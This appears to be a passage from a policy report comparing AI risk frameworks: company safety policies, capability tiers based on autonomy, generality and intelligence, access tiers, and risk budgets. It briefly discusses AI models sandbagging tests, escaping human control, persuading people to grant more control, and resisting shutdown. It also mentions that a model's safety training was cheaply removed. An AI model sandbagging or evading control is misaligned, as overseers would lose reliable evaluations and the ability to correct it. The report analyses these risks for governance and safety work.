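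### Who decides, and under what pressure

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that management makes the final decision. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. These tests help measure the capability axis, but testing a model doesn't by itself give the testers the power to hold it back.

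Companies can also revise the frameworks themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic, since a determined employee is very hard to stop. But it moved the boundary without changing the capability threshold.

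A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on a published roadmap and regular risk reports and gives the company more freedom in how it responds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI is less critical, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. Both views can be right. The public can learn more about what a company will do from an honest policy, but a commitment does little to limit a company that drops it when keeping it becomes difficult.

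Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it is not neutral, but anyone can compare the old and new policies.

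There is a reasonable argument for letting a company exceed its limit once a competitor has done so. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may prevent little harm and let the less careful developer take the lead. But the condition makes the safe region depend partly on what competitors have released, which is unrelated to how safe the company's own model is. Suppose five companies each promise to stop at a certain capability unless a competitor goes past it. If one of them misjudges a test and releases a model above that limit, the other four are free to follow, even though their safeguards have not improved.

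OpenAI's pauses in August show that a company will sometimes accept delays for safety. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody outside the company could have required them.

### Separate domains, combined harms

Company frameworks mostly assess one kind of danger at a time. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with its own thresholds. It lists five more subjects for research, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It handles persuasion outside the framework.

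However, persuasion and hacking can work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacking a company from outside succeeds 5% of the time. It could also try to talk an employee into revealing a password, which works half the time. With a password, its attack succeeds 60% of the time, so the combined method succeeds 30% of the time. A cyber test on a network with no people in it would show only the 5% success rate, and the persuasion test might not count towards the decision.

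Sandbagging creates a different kind of coupling. It does no direct harm, but if a model can hide its abilities, its results in every other domain are less trustworthy. A developer that finds signs of sandbagging should therefore lower all its capability thresholds, or at least widen the margins.

The safeguards also have gaps between domains. The critic of OpenAI's 2025 revision noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. A model could therefore be very good at AI research without triggering them. OpenAI has since partly closed this gap. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whichever domain they are strong in.

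Testing every combination would take a lot of work, but a developer could start with the few most useful to attackers, such as hacking with persuasion, and test each as a single task from beginning to end.

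## Tiers based on autonomy, generality, capability and access

Some proposals classify an AI system by general traits, such as how independently it acts and how many kinds of task it can do, whereas company frameworks mostly judge one danger at a time. Two of these proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) and the access model by Toh and Jain, use similar traits but combine them by different rules, so the same system can rank near the bottom of one scale and at the top of the other.

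### Danger from three traits together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most acute risks arise when a system combines three traits: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). The initials spell AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence.

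His main evidence is people, who have all three traits. He thinks the combination is what makes them so effective and so different from existing software. AI with the same combination could replace people instead of helping them.

Systems that lack autonomy, generality or capability help show why the combination matters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats any person at its task, but it can't do anything else and doesn't act by itself. A trading bot acts by itself but can only trade. A general assistant might act by itself, but if it constantly makes mistakes, competent people can stop it. A system with all three traits could pursue a goal for weeks, change its methods when something blocked it, and outperform the people trying to stop it.

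This is a good argument about loss of control, though it rests on one example, humans. It applies less to misuse, because a person can supply whatever the machine lacks. Aguirre doesn't claim that systems with fewer traits are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with more traits to a pet tiger.

He would first apply the idea through liability law. Developers and operators of a system with all three traits would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is guaranteed to be safe. A self-driving car is narrow, so existing rules would still apply to it.

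The tiers are meant to make companies leave out one trait, but some companies might only appear to do so. For example, an agent that asks for approval before every action looks passive, even if its users approve everything without reading it. Aguirre partly addresses this by requiring that a passive system stay passive after modest modification, so a confirmation button that anyone can remove wouldn't qualify a system as passive.

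### The institute's five tiers

The Future of Life Institute, with which Aguirre is affiliated, uses the same idea to define risk tiers. A regulator counts how many of the three traits are strong.

| Tier | Strong traits | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
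| RT3 | Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | Any number, if the system exceeds a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system has strong autonomy if it can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, can do things its developers didn't specifically train it for, and can learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

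AlphaFold has one strong trait, intelligence, so it is in RT1. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was general but unreliable, is also in RT1. OpenAI's o3 was both general and expert, which puts it in RT2. In its examples, the institute also counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, as general and intelligent. MuZero therefore needs the same assessment as o3, although a chess-playing program seems unlikely to do much harm.

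Counting traits also hides how close a system is to each threshold. A system that falls just short on all three traits is in RT0, which imposes no duties, but slight improvements on all three would move it to RT3. And if regulators count traits for each model separately, a company could connect a general planner, an expert problem-solver and an autonomous robot controller, each in RT1, to make a system with all three traits. Regulators would have to classify the connected system as a whole.

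RT3 is close to a ban for now. Aguirre notes that people can prove simple properties of quite short programs, and hopes that AI will extend this to much larger ones. Nobody has proved that a large language model will never resist being switched off. The always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra seem to meet all three definitions, so nobody could deploy them under the institute's rule. Aguirre's own version of the tiers instead requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is below an authorised level. A safety case is easier to produce than a proof, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

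### Where the compute caps fall

The compute caps that trigger RT4 are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running the system. They apply regardless of how autonomous, general or capable the system is, so they would also rule out a very large weather model. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the threshold for the ban proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and as of early 2025 no company had trained a model with that much compute.

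Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person, which is at most a ten-thousandth of the speed cap. He also estimates that o3, at its most expensive setting, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each ARC test puzzle, which a competent person can solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that person's speed would take about 10^20 FLOP per second, so the cap would have held o3 to about human speed. The cap doesn't seem to limit how many copies a company may run at once.

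Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than the European Commission does, by including the parent model's training compute in a distilled model's total. The student model in the earlier example would therefore count as about 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10^24.

He would phase the caps in. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and within about a year require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would later take over and could raise or lower the caps.

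Compute caps would probably have to fall as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a cap might not be useful for long if the most capable systems improve as quickly.

### The same traits as research targets

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for AI safety research. They adopted the same three traits and also concluded that systems with all three are the hardest to control. They added a robotic lawn mower as an example of autonomy alone. They judged that a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence but would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive.

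The group used the traits to organise research but did not set tiers or limits. Developers can reduce autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment where its mistakes do little damage. They can reduce generality with "unlearning", which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. They can reduce intelligence by using a weaker model when the task doesn't need a strong one.

At least one of these methods, unlearning, is still fragile. The best techniques withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining by someone who wants the knowledge back. Leaving the material out of the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later. A regulator who moved a model to a lower tier because of unlearning would therefore need to know whether outsiders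 could retrain it.

The Singapore consensus shows that the three traits have become a common way to describe the problem, but it adds little independent evidence for them. Future of Life Institute staff helped write it, and its diagram of the traits comes from Aguirre's essay.

### The SAFE AI Operating Point

Counting how many of these traits a system has doesn't limit how far any one of them may go. In August 2026 the SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed an upper limit called the SAFE AI Operating Point. Toh and Jain, who belong to the foundation, describe it as the level of capability and autonomy beyond which people can't keep effective control. Under the proposal, developers should run their systems below that level.

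The limit depends on capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. The reasoning is that a capability threshold alone won't stop an AI system from going out of control. This is sensible, because a country with working inspections and a model that behaves predictably can presumably manage more capability than a country with neither.

But the five dimensions disappear when Toh and Jain write the limit down. It becomes

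C ≤ C_max,

where C is capability and C_max is the highest level that anyone may build or deploy. Autonomy, which is part of the definition, isn't in the formula. Nor is there anything to show how C_max would change if governance improved or behaviour got worse. They give no value for it, no unit and no method for combining the five dimensions. As it stands, the operating point is a single-metric limit with a list of things to consider when somebody chooses the number.

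### Who may use a system

Toh and Jain supplement the ceiling with rules about who can obtain a capability, because one that is harmless for most people to have may be dangerous in the hands of a few.

| Access tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can anyone download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Everyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2 | Research, development and experiments | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
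| 3 | The most capable systems and the most serious uses | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | No |

They restrict downloads because a developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off a user or fix a fault, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Tests of the original model also provide little information about modified versions. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar with about a hundred examples.

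Regulators assign the tier using four axes. They judge capability by training compute, benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities matter most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. Regulators rate autonomy on a five-level scale. A level 0 system only answers prompts, a level 2 system carries out plans with human checkpoints, and a level 4 system can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. A rating of level 3 or 4 makes Tier 3 more likely.

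The domain axis covers the consequences of failure, which are greater in aviation or biological design than in most office work. The last axis combines the declared purpose with evidence of safety. A developer can't get a lower tier by calling a powerful agent educational, and a system whose safeguards are easy to remove may go up a tier until the developer shows otherwise.

Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest decides:

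T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

An AI language tutor might score 1 on every axis. If its developer lets it act for long periods on a pupil's behalf, its autonomy score and overall tier both rise to 3, even though its capability hasn't changed.

Under this rule, Tier 1 is a box, because a system stays in it only if it is within the Tier 1 limit on every axis. The institute's count crudely couples the axes, because RT1 allows strong autonomy only if generality and intelligence are both weak.

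### How quickly access should narrow

Tiers are coarse, so Toh and Jain also propose a sliding limit,

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S).

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously), and B is the highest value of X allowed. B must not rise as capability C, autonomy A or the consequences in the domain D increase, and it must not fall as demonstrated safety S improves. B reaches zero at the capability ceiling.

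They don't give a formula for B, but they suggest how to derive one. A regulator sets the highest tolerable risk, then allows the widest access that keeps risk at or below that level, accounting for how controls weaken as more people gain access.

A toy version makes this concrete. Suppose a system would do H times the tolerable harm if anyone could download it. With very narrow access, controls prevent a share S of that harm, and this share falls steadily to zero as access widens to everyone. The harm that remains is H × (1 − S(1 − X)), and keeping it at or below 1 requires

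X ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/H)/S.

| Harm if anyone can download it, as a multiple of the tolerable level | Widest access if controls prevent at most 80% | Widest access if controls prevent at most 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 38% | 44% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 10 | Too dangerous at any level of access | 0% |

(Some harm remains even at zero access because thieves might steal the model or the developer might misuse it.)

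In this version, the ceiling is the point where even the best controls leave too much harm, so it doesn't have to come from a separate report. It doubles from 5 to 10 when the controls improve from 80% to 90% effective, a change that a fixed C_max would not reflect. If regulators set C_max separately, it may also conflict with the access limit, permitting systems that are too dangerous for anyone to use or forbidding some that a few people could use safely.

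### A car, an agent and a virology model

The two schemes classify several familiar systems differently. Toh and Jain do not publish exact cut-offs, so the access tiers here are an interpretation of their criteria.

| System | Strong traits | Risk tier | Axis that decides | Access tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple language tutor | Generality | RT1 | None above 1 | 1 |
| Expert virology model that only answers questions | Intelligence | RT1 | Domain | 3 |
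| Self-driving car that matches expert drivers | Autonomy, intelligence | RT2 | Autonomy, purpose | 3 |
| General autonomous agent at expert level | All three | RT3 | Capability, autonomy, purpose | 3 |

RT2 is a reasonable tier for the self-driving car. The manufacturer would have to register the car and show that its risk of major harm is below an authorised level, much as European rules already require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk. A car that drove worse than an expert would drop to RT1 and need only audits, which is odd because a worse driver is more dangerous.

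Access Tier 3 fits a driverless taxi company, which can keep full records and doesn't publish its software, but not a family that wants to buy the car, since only vetted organisations would get access. The criteria put any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, including the robotic lawn mower. Toh and Jain wrote the scheme for language models and the agents built on them, and these results suggest that it shouldn't be applied far beyond those systems without changes.

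The general agent is at or near the top of both scales, and nobody would be allowed to build it if it exceeded either ceiling. The duties still differ, since the institute requires proof that the agent is controllable, while Toh and Jain restrict who can use it. A regulator could impose both requirements.

Counting strong traits works poorly for the virology model, which might help someone start an epidemic but faces no stricter requirements than the tutor because it has only one strong trait. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, an exception that would let a single trait determine the tier.

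### A rule for each threat

Setting tiers by how many of three properties an AI system has (autonomy, generality and capability) suits the risk of loss of control. To escape human control and stay free, a system has to act without instructions, cope with unfamiliar obstacles and outdo the people pursuing it. If it lacks any of these abilities, those people have a good chance of stopping it, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest duties for systems with all three.

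Misuse requires fewer traits in the AI system because a person can supply the others. A criminal with a laboratory can decide what to make, adapt the plan and do the physical work, and may need only expert advice from the system. A very high score on one axis is then enough to make the system dangerous, so it is safer to set the tier by the axis with the highest risk. The same rule also suits accidents in places such as power stations, where a controller can do great damage without being general or highly capable.

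Each rule works poorly when regulators use it for the wrong threat. Counting high scores allows the virology model with only an audit, while the worst-axis rule tightly restricts lawn mowers. A regulator could run both tests and attach different duties to each, such as requiring proof that a system can be controlled if it has a high count, and limiting access to vetted users if it has one extreme score. Companies would then face two classifications, but each would have a clear reason.

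*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) would change the axes. It argues that more intelligence helps a system search among the actions it can already take, though the need to run experiments still slows it down. More control, such as over critical infrastructure, gives the system new actions. The paper therefore recommends that regulators limit control first, and also limit what models can learn in training or look up later.

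This is close to Apollo Research's case for restricting permissions and faces the same difficulty: a very intelligent system might persuade people to give it more control. The paper argues that a decisive transfer of control would still have to pass through institutions and technical barriers. It acknowledges that its measures would fail against an agent that got around those barriers and acted before anyone could respond.

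### Whether the traits are independent

Both schemes treat the traits as separate, but Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one tends to raise the others. It may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on this. Suppose that each of the three traits is strong in 20% of systems.

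| Rule | Systems it covers if the traits are independent | Systems it covers if the traits always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| All three strong | 0.8% | 20% |
| At least two strong | 10.4% | 20% |
| At least one strong | 48.8% | 20% |

If the traits are independent, the strictest rule covers about 60 times as many systems as the loosest. If they always occur together, every system has all of them or none, so the rules agree and only one of the three traits would need measuring. Real systems are somewhere in between. AlphaFold shows that intelligence can occur without the other two traits, but general models may well be moving towards the right-hand column.

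Autonomy is the least stable of the three because users can add it. Someone who downloads a general, expert model can connect it to tools and let it run, which turns an RT2 system into an RT3 system without new training. The institute's definition covers what a system is able to do. Aguirre's wording is the better test for downloadable models because it also covers what a system "can easily be made to perform".

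Autonomy levels 0 to 4 are ordinal, so they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. Level 4 isn't twice as autonomous as level 2. Taking the highest of four tiers requires only a ranking, so it avoids the problem with units that affected the 45-degree line. But somebody still has to decide that a 3 for autonomy is as serious as a 3 for domain.

The sliding access limit needs real numbers, but none exist. Toh and Jain say their curves are illustrative. For a system halfway to the ceiling, a straight line allows 50% access, but their conditions also permit one curve that allows 75% and another that allows 25%. It is also unclear whether 50% access would mean access for half the population or for everyone under moderate checks. Records of misuse for downloadable and restricted models of similar ability would help to choose between the curves, if researchers could trace incidents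 to particular models.

### Who holds what others can't have

Restricting access to the most capable models gives the few companies, governments and approved organisations that have them influence over everyone else. Open models let people run AI privately, adapt it to neglected languages, check published research and avoid depending on a few suppliers. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open models, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later.

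Toh and Jain accept that their model concentrates capability. They propose keeping Tier 2 broad and opening Tier 3 to vetted researchers and auditors, which they say manages this problem without removing it. They also want independent public bodies to assign the tiers, so that a company can't declare its rivals' customers unfit.

Giving vetted users more access helps with research but does less to spread power. An auditor who can test a model still can't use it to compete with its owner, and the body that vets users gains power itself. A government could deny its critics access and claim safety as the reason. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

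The formula also omits this problem, because in its access limit, risk only rises as more people get access. If regulators also counted the harm a small group could do with a capability nobody else had, very narrow access could be dangerous, and the permitted range would need both a lower and an upper limit, like the Doughnut.

Restrictions may also work only for a while. On common benchmarks, open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. Toh and Jain expect some models to leak and some developers to publish regardless, so they claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. If one country keeps a model in Tier 3 and a developer elsewhere releases an equally capable one nine months later, the restriction has given people nine months to patch software and prepare defences. It has also given the approved users a nine-month advantage over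 everyone else.

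## Risk budgets: boundaries derived from tolerable harm

Toh and Jain's sliding access limit starts from the highest risk a regulator will tolerate, but they give no value for it. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and rocket launches have long set such values. If AI regulators did the same, they could derive limits on capability, access and safeguards from a tolerable amount of harm. They could also divide the total into risk budgets, one for each source of risk.

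### From tolerable harm to a test score

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm itself rather than something that may lead to it. With risk thresholds, a company can also express biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same limit. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each danger may tolerate far more harm from one than from the other without noticing. Writing down a tolerable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that an estimate is fine after seeing it.

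Risk budgets require someone to estimate the risk, which is difficult. Testers can learn what a model can do by running it, but to estimate the risk they would also need to know how many people would try to misuse it, how many of those would have succeeded without it, and how well society would cope. There are few past incidents to learn from, and governments hold much of the intelligence about attackers while companies hold the knowledge about models. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator would have to check their estimates.

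Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a tolerable level of risk, use it to help work out which capability would push risk above that level, and then make most decisions by testing for that capability. As an invented example, suppose society tolerates one additional successful attack a century, or 0.01 a year, and 20 groups attempt an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01/20 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Researchers could run trials to find the test score at which a model gives that much help, and use that score as the capability threshold. If safeguards kept nine in ten of the groups from using the model, the permitted increase for each remaining group would be ten times as large.

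Company safety frameworks mostly lack the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers still mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which indicate that harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it more or less likely. If a threshold isn't tied to a specific harm, it is hard to determine how strong the safeguards need to be.

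### How other regulators choose a number

In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator of a plant at 1 in 50,000 would have to keep adding safety measures until the next one cost grossly more than it was worth. The upper limit rules out the most dangerous plants, whatever it would cost to improve them, and the lower limit stops regulators from demanding ever more spending on tiny risks. Critics say the rule for the middle zone is vague and can stifle innovation.

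According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have chosen such numbers in several ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's revenue per life lost, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. That method would work badly for AI, because revenue doesn't measure benefits such as scientific advances. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

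There is much less agreement about large accidents. One death every year and 1,000 deaths once every 1,000 years both average one death a year, but many regulators treat them differently and set separate limits for different numbers of deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A frequency of one in 10 million would be acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but it is a hundred times the level that is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. The two limits cover different activities, but a gap this large probably also reflects different attitudes to catastrophe.

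The unit of time also matters, because a limit per hour of use lets total risk grow with use. If a fleet flies 20 million hours a year and just meets the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a failure that prevents a safe landing would be expected about once in 50 years. If the fleet's hours double, it would be expected about once in 25 years, although every aircraft still complies. A limit per conversation with an AI model would have the same weakness, since companies could add users without breaking it. An annual limit on total risk would avoid this. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit the business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period.

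### One limit on risk, many dimensions

We can write a risk threshold as

R(x) ≤ R_max,

where x stands for all the dimensions that affect the harm, R(x) is the resulting risk, and R_max is the highest risk that society tolerates. This looks like a single-metric limit, and in a sense it is one, because it caps one quantity. But it also defines a region in the underlying dimensions. In the misuse model from the start, the limit of 0.05 successful misuses a year permitted a 5% chance of success with 1 million users and a 0.5% chance with 10 million. Nobody had to add a rule about how the two dimensions interact, because the formula for risk already contained it.

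A risk threshold therefore differs from a compute threshold in what it measures, not in how many numbers the rule contains. Compute is only one input, whereas R covers every dimension that matters, provided that whoever wrote the function included them all. When the misuse model left out the fact that more capable models attract more misusers, it showed a tenfold margin that didn't exist. A regulator who adopts a risk threshold has to defend the function as well as the limit.

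### Dividing the total

US launch regulators once limited the risk from each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, mainly to simplify licensing. The maximum total risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but the permitted region, which had been a box, became about six times as large. For example, a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have broken the old rules but meets the new one.

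Separate budgets still have an advantage, because a different team can manage each one without constantly asking the others how much risk they are using. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply this idea to AI. CENTRY is a mathematical model for estimating and controlling the risk of an AI system while people are using it. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up. They then divide it among three sources:

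R ≈ R_data + R_hardware + R_model.

Each source of risk (data, hardware and model) has a budget, and the budgets add up to the total tolerable risk. The "feasible design region" contains every system that stays within all three budgets, so it is a box like the old launch limits. With budgets of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, a system whose data contribute 0.05 and whose hardware and model contribute 0.01 each is outside the region, although its total risk of 0.07 is below the tolerable 0.10.

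Nobody can observe these three risks directly, so CENTRY monitors the AI system's inputs and outputs, predicts the next ones, and infers from the errors in its predictions which source has probably become riskier. It can then change how the system uses its data, hardware or models, for example by switching off a source of information.

Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain demanding conditions, this keeps all three risks within budget for a set period with a chosen probability. CENTRY must estimate the chance of a breach accurately and have interventions that can keep that chance low enough. The proof also divides the permitted chance of failure among the risk sources and time steps. If the chance of any breach over ten steps must be at most 5%, each of the 30 combinations of source and step gets about 0.17%. This division is always safe because the chance that at least one of several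 events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The total harm from several events, however, can exceed the sum of the harms each would cause alone.

### The medication assistant

Banerjee and Raju illustrate CENTRY with an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special monitoring is needed, without citing a source or suggesting a review. CENTRY had assigned a 96% probability to a cautious answer, which left 4% for this one. The surprise score is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. CENTRY then rates the three sources.

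| Source of risk | Rating | Highest permitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.036 | 0.2 |

CENTRY switches off a source of doubtful origin that the assistant had been using, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02. When the clinician later asks the same question, the assistant recommends a careful review.

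The example shows how the calculations lead from an odd answer to a specific intervention. It doesn't test whether CENTRY would find the right cause, because Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers, including the effect of the intervention. They acknowledge this and add that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally. They propose sensible tests, such as degrading only the data and checking that only the data rating rises.

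The example also doesn't derive its limits from tolerable harm. Each rating is the probability that a hidden risk variable is above zero, so a limit of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of injured patients. Someone would still have to work out how the ratings relate to injuries.

CENTRY can need a lot of data to identify which of two sources has changed. According to Banerjee and Raju's formula, being right 95% of the time takes about 40 observations if the change is as large as the random noise in each observation, and about 630 if the change is a quarter as large. The formula assumes that each source leaves a distinct trace and that the observations are independent, but successive messages in one conversation usually aren't independent.

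### When two sources make each other worse

An unreliable source does limited damage if the model admits that it is unsure. An overconfident model does limited damage if its sources are good. Together they can give a clinician a wrong answer that sounds certain. To represent this, let x be the risk from the data and y the risk from the model, and suppose that

R = x + y + 4xy,

with a total limit of 0.10. The obvious budgets are 0.05 each. If both sources use their whole budget, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.11. Each team has complied and the system is still over the limit.

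Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three sources are independent, and they expect whoever calibrates the ratings to assign the effects of interactions to the individual sources. If the extra 0.01 is divided equally, each source has a risk of 0.055, which exceeds its budget and reveals the problem. But the data team can then exceed its budget because the model team changed something, so the budgets no longer let the teams work separately. Banerjee and Raju also prove that if interactions add at most ε, meeting every budget keeps the total below the limit plus ε. In this case that bound is 0.11, which is more than society agreed to tolerate.

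One remedy is to put the interaction into the rule. The permitted model risk is then

y ≤ (0.10 − x)/(1 + 4x).

The model risk can be up to about 0.074 if the data risk is 0.02, but only about 0.042 if the data risk is 0.05. Setting the limits this way uses the whole risk budget, but each team has to know what the other is doing.

The regulator could also hold back a reserve of 0.01 for interactions and divide the remaining 0.09, which gives 0.045 each and a total of 0.098 at worst. Tightening each budget to 0.045 would give the same numbers, but a regulator with an explicit reserve can release some of it if tests show that the interaction is weak.

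The right budget depends on the strength of the interaction, shown here as the number in front of xy.

| Strength of interaction | Total if both sources use 0.05 | Largest safe budget for each source |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (the risks partly cancel) | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.031 |

A weak interaction barely changes the total risk, but a strong one can double it, and budgets of 0.045 would then allow a total of 0.171. A reserve is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how strongly the sources interact, and such estimates barely exist for AI. Before dividing up the budget, testers could measure risks in combination, such as the bad source with the overconfident model.

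### Estimating risk in broad bands

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by tracing the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and calculating how likely each is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. Unlike a power grid, an AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, so assessors trace paths from the model's abilities to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

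Rough estimates can be enough for a decision. Suppose an assessor estimates that a certain cyber-attack has a 0.1 to 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 billion to $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. Anywhere in that range, the model passes if society tolerates $1 billion a year and fails if it tolerates only $100,000. If the limit falls inside the range, at $10 million for example, the developer needs better evidence or stronger safeguards. Raman and colleagues recommend building safety margins into thresholds to allow for this kind of uncertainty.

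For catastrophes that have never happened, the range may be much wider. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for such events rest on debatable assumptions and may suggest "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. If the chance of a disaster could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a million, almost any limit a regulator might choose falls inside the range, and giving a precise number could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

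Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that other thresholds contain the same judgement, but less visibly. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can encode a tolerance for risk implicitly. Suppose, in the earlier example of 20 groups, that a company sets its threshold at a test score that sounds reasonable. If a model just below that score raises each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the company has accepted one additional attack a century. If the true figure is 5 points, it has accepted one a year. The company is just as uncertain about the true figure if it never calculates the number of attacks.

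This reply is right that nobody can avoid the judgement, but that doesn't make the estimates good enough to enforce. Two honest assessors' risk estimates for the same model might differ by a factor of a thousand, but they would probably agree much more closely on its test scores. That is a good reason to use risk estimates to choose and defend capability thresholds, and to base routine decisions on tests. Researchers can at least improve written estimates by comparing them with near misses and small incidents. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that it is harder for any of them to aim for a convenient total.

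### Small increases and harms that accumulate

Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. This is reasonable for dangers such as cyber-attacks, which happened before AI. Developers should measure the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

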